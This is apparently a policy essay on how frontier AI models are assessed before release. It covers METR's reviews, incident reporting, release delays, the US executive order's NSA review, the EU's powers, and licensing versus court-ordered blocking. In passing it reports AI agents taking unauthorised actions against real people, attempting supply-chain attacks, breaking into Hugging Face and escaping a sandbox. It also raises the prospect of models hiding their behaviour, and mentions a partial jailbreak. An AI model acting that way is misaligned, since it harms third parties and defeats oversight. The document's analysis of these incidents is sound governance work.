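METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is Anthropic's own threshold for AI research. According to Globaia's summary, METR's figure for progress on benchmarks was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, which shows why access to internal models matters.

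The weakness of periodic assessment is that AI systems can become more capable between exercises. About four months passed between the end of METR's first exercise and the start of the second, long enough for ability to double if it doubles every four months. Reviews also take time. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, and its review of the same section of the August report on November 5.

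The reviews can still lead to corrections. After the first one, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report. But the assessor depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusions about it. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

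### Learning from incidents

Incidents can reveal abilities and behaviours that no test covered. In a routine AISI cyber evaluation, for example, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on. On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations of the same kind of behaviour, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

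If every developer and tester had to report incidents like this, others could start testing for the new danger within weeks. Reports of near misses would be especially useful because they give the same warning before anybody gets hurt.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some of the others may have arrangements they have not made public.

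Incident reporting always comes after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor main defence against a disaster that might happen only once. It also depends on someone noticing the incident, so if models get better at hiding their behaviour, the number of reports could fall even as the danger grows.

### Waiting until assessment is complete

The most direct remedy is to delay each release until the tests are finished, so that the public never uses an untested model, however fast capabilities grow. OpenAI delayed Astra's largest planned training run and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely, so a large developer can tolerate at least some delay. A government with 30 days of access before release could run METR's existing tests but probably could not develop a new set.

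Delaying a release does not slow progress inside the company. If a developer keeps training during a two-month delay and capability doubles every four months, its best internal model will be about 1.4 times as capable by the end. Its staff and internal agents may already be using that model. To protect them as well, the company would have to delay internal use or further training, which is a much bigger sacrifice than delaying the release.

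Competitors also limit what a delay can achieve. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If one developer holds back a model for six months, attackers may be able to download a similar one by then. The delay is still useful if defenders use those months to fix their software, but the developer would have little reason to extend it much further unless others waited too.

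Developers also need to decide what counts as a complete assessment. If they list the required tests beforehand, everyone knows when testing is finished, but the list may leave out a new danger. If they don't, staff who want to release the model can stop testing early, and those who oppose release can keep asking for more tests.

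## Who should decide that a model may be released

At present, the developer usually decides when a model has been tested enough and whether the results justify releasing it. The main alternatives are an independent assessor and the state, and each of the three has an advantage over the others.

### The case for each decision-maker

The developer knows the system best, because its staff have the training records, the failed tests, the unreleased successors and recent logs of what internal agents did. They can also act on a worry before they can prove it to anybody else. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and a regulator would probably have needed weeks to learn what the company's safety staff already knew. But a developer earns money from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if somebody uses the model to attack a hospital.

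An independent assessor earns nothing extra when a model goes on sale, so outsiders have more reason to believe a favourable report. An assessor that works with several companies can also notice when one of them accepts a risk that made another stop. The main weakness of independent assessors is that they depend on the developer for access and data.

The state answers to the public and can make rules that are binding on companies. It also holds secret information about threats, which developers and ordinary auditors cannot take into account. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a foreign government is trying to break into a certain brand of power-station software, which makes a model's skill with that software more dangerous than one would judge from its test scores.

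But the state has its own interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 5 presidential memorandum directing US national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals". The government is therefore a customer for the models it reviews, and may want them soon.

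### What independence took at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is for outsiders to be independent, even when the company cooperates.

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free computing credits for its experiments. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controlled much of the work. It set the period covered, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but not of how well OpenAI had supervised them, which matters more for deciding whether to trust the company with the next release.

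Three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. METR had planned only the first, from July 29 to 31. The investigators returned in early August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and again in mid-August because their second report had noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts only then, which changed some of the investigators' beliefs. For example, until the third visit they thought "PHASEONE" on the agents' message board was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

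The three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If each of them worked eight hours a day for the six days, they had 144 hours in total, or less than seven minutes per transcript. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

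An assessor can refuse the developer's money and still depend on its goodwill. A fully independent assessor would choose its own scope, get the complete records at the start, publish without the developer's permission, and be able to return even if the developer disliked its last report. A private group can't insist on any of this unless a law or contract gives it the right.

Large US developers have promised to accept more outside scrutiny. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor,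 reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The deadline makes the promise easier to check, but the companies will hire their own auditors. An auditor who expects to lose a client over a critical report has a reason to soften it. Accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict, and US law has required a public board to inspect their work since 2002. There appears to be no such board for AI auditors.

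### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The US government's own approach to reviewing models rests on an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), create a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also choose the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
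2. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

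The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models. It does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days.

The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was average at hacking but could help a novice make a pathogen would not have to be classed as a covered frontier model, even if its developer's own framework treated biological risk as serious.

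An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, Trump rejected it in May after speaking to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". Avoiding delays makes companies more likely to volunteer, but it also leaves little time to fix any problems found in the review.

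Taking part in the program is voluntary, but a developer can't refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Because the benchmark is secret, the developer can't effectively dispute the designation either.

The order describes the programme as voluntary, but after events in June, companies may not feel free to turn down a review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its new models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks said that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", while the company's chief executive argued that the bypass at issue did not remove the model's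 guardrails. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners they had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

### What is public about the August framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4, officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies, which agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with such meetings, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

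| Part of the framework | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Not classified, but the White House decided not to publish it |
| Models covered | Reportedly closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days |
| Version to submit | Reportedly one that is nearly ready to launch |
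| Reviewers | Reportedly officials from several agencies |
| Trusted partners | No public list |

CBS News (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the White House had still not released the text.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A test based on the NSA's knowledge of attacks could teach those attacks to anyone who read it, and published questions could end up in a model's training data. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. The order also requires protections for developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

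These reasons don't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. An attacker would learn very little from knowing how it defines "state-of-the-art" or which official signs off on a review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, calls the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don’t endanger the public" and argues that it can't work if only the companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, also objects, describing it as a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published.

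Smaller developers complain that they may have to compete with "government-approved" models without knowing how to get the same approval. Open-weight models reportedly fall outside the framework, which spares their developers some work. The framework therefore leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, though a voluntary American review probably could not have covered them.

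During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. If the report is accurate, this would be a significant step. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but does not require them to pause that use while someone else reviews the model.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

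Under the order, the NSA helps to write the standard and then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this concentrates authority "with no outside validation". If the benchmark leaves out a common kind of attack, a model that excels at that attack will score too low to qualify, and the people best placed to notice the omission are the same people who overlooked the attack.

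Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the US programme for checking cloud services. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a water company or rural hospital could tell whether it qualified.

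This would let outsiders catch technical errors without publishing the benchmark. It would take time out of a 30-day review, although Liu thinks the loss is manageable. But the centres are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The centres could probably tell the NSA that its test was too easy, but they would find it harder to say that the department wanted a model approved for its own use.

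Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further and put a civilian agency in charge. According to Nolan, she argued that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's threat information, so Congress would have to decide how much of that information the agency could see and whether the NSA could overrule the agency.

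### National testing bodies and the dispute over Britain

Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test models but have no power to block them. In the United States, NIST does this testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that NIST reached agreements in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public access to the results.

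Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more, but it depends on American companies for early access. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. According to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

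The administration soon reversed the request, according to an October 11 report in The Telegraph. Reuters repeated both stories without confirming either, and neither the companies nor the US government had responded to its questions when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request probably happened, since a senior official described it, but no public document shows exactly what the White House asked for.

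A government has some reason to test a model first if it expects the model to find flaws in the government's own networks. Making an ally wait has a drawback, though, because a second tester often finds something new. For example, the British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that other outside testers had not found.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it can intervene afterwards. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can require access to a model so that it or outside experts it appoints can evaluate it. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and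 fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would solve several of METR's problems, because an evaluator working for the Commission wouldn't need an invitation. But they may not extend to companies' own tests, where the 2026 incidents happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests.

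Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to sell. Lawmakers wrote the exemption so that researchers could experiment without a regulator's involvement, and a company would run fewer experiments if it had to comply with the full Act before each one.

However, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from *developing* them, as well as from selling and using them. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did reach real systems, but the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, so an escape from a sandbox doesn't clearly fit the definition.

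A court could reasonably distinguish models already sold in Europe from models that have never been for sale. A developer's duties for a model it already sells arguably continue while it runs further tests. For a model that has never been for sale, it is harder to argue that the exemption doesn't apply. This would be odd, since the most capable and least understood models are usually the unreleased ones.

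By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. It had not announced a formal investigation of either company by early December, but Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that it planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. OpenAI may have another argument because its agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the developers' duties had applied since August 2025.

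### A licence or a court order

US lawmakers have proposed giving the government more formal power over AI releases. The proposals differ mainly in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is a weaker version of this. It would prohibit companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Companies would not have to pass the tests, so the requirement is closer to a compulsory version of the 30-day review than to an aircraft certificate.

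Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

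| | Full licensing | Court-ordered blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove something | The developer, that the risk is acceptable | The government, that a catastrophe is imminent |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model stays off the market | The release goes ahead |
| What risk assessment must provide | An agreed limit, and an upper estimate of the total risk that is below it | A specific path to disaster, and evidence that it is likely and close |
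| Likeliest mistake | Holding back a safe model | Releasing a dangerous one |

Suppose assessors estimate that a new model has between a 0.5% and a 10% chance of enabling a catastrophic attack in its first year. If the licensing limit is 1%, the developer can't get a licence, because the risk may be as high as ten times the limit. If the government instead needs a court order to block the release, and the judge requires at least a 50% chance of an attack, the government can't get the order. Current estimates are so uncertain that many frontier models could be blocked under one law and released under the other.

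A licensing body therefore has to estimate the total risk, including dangers that nobody has listed. That is the hardest thing to estimate, and a strict body might approve almost nothing. In a court case, the government has to establish only one danger, which is much easier. In June, it would probably have lost such a case over Fable 5, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers would then have avoided a suspension of more than two weeks.

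If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, a court order also has to come before the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The government would need to see the model, find the danger and prepare its case before the release, but Executive Order 14409 gives it at most 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. Court orders would be a much stronger safeguard if developers had to give the government access beforehand, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require. The judge would still need someone who works for neither the developer nor the government to explain the evidence.
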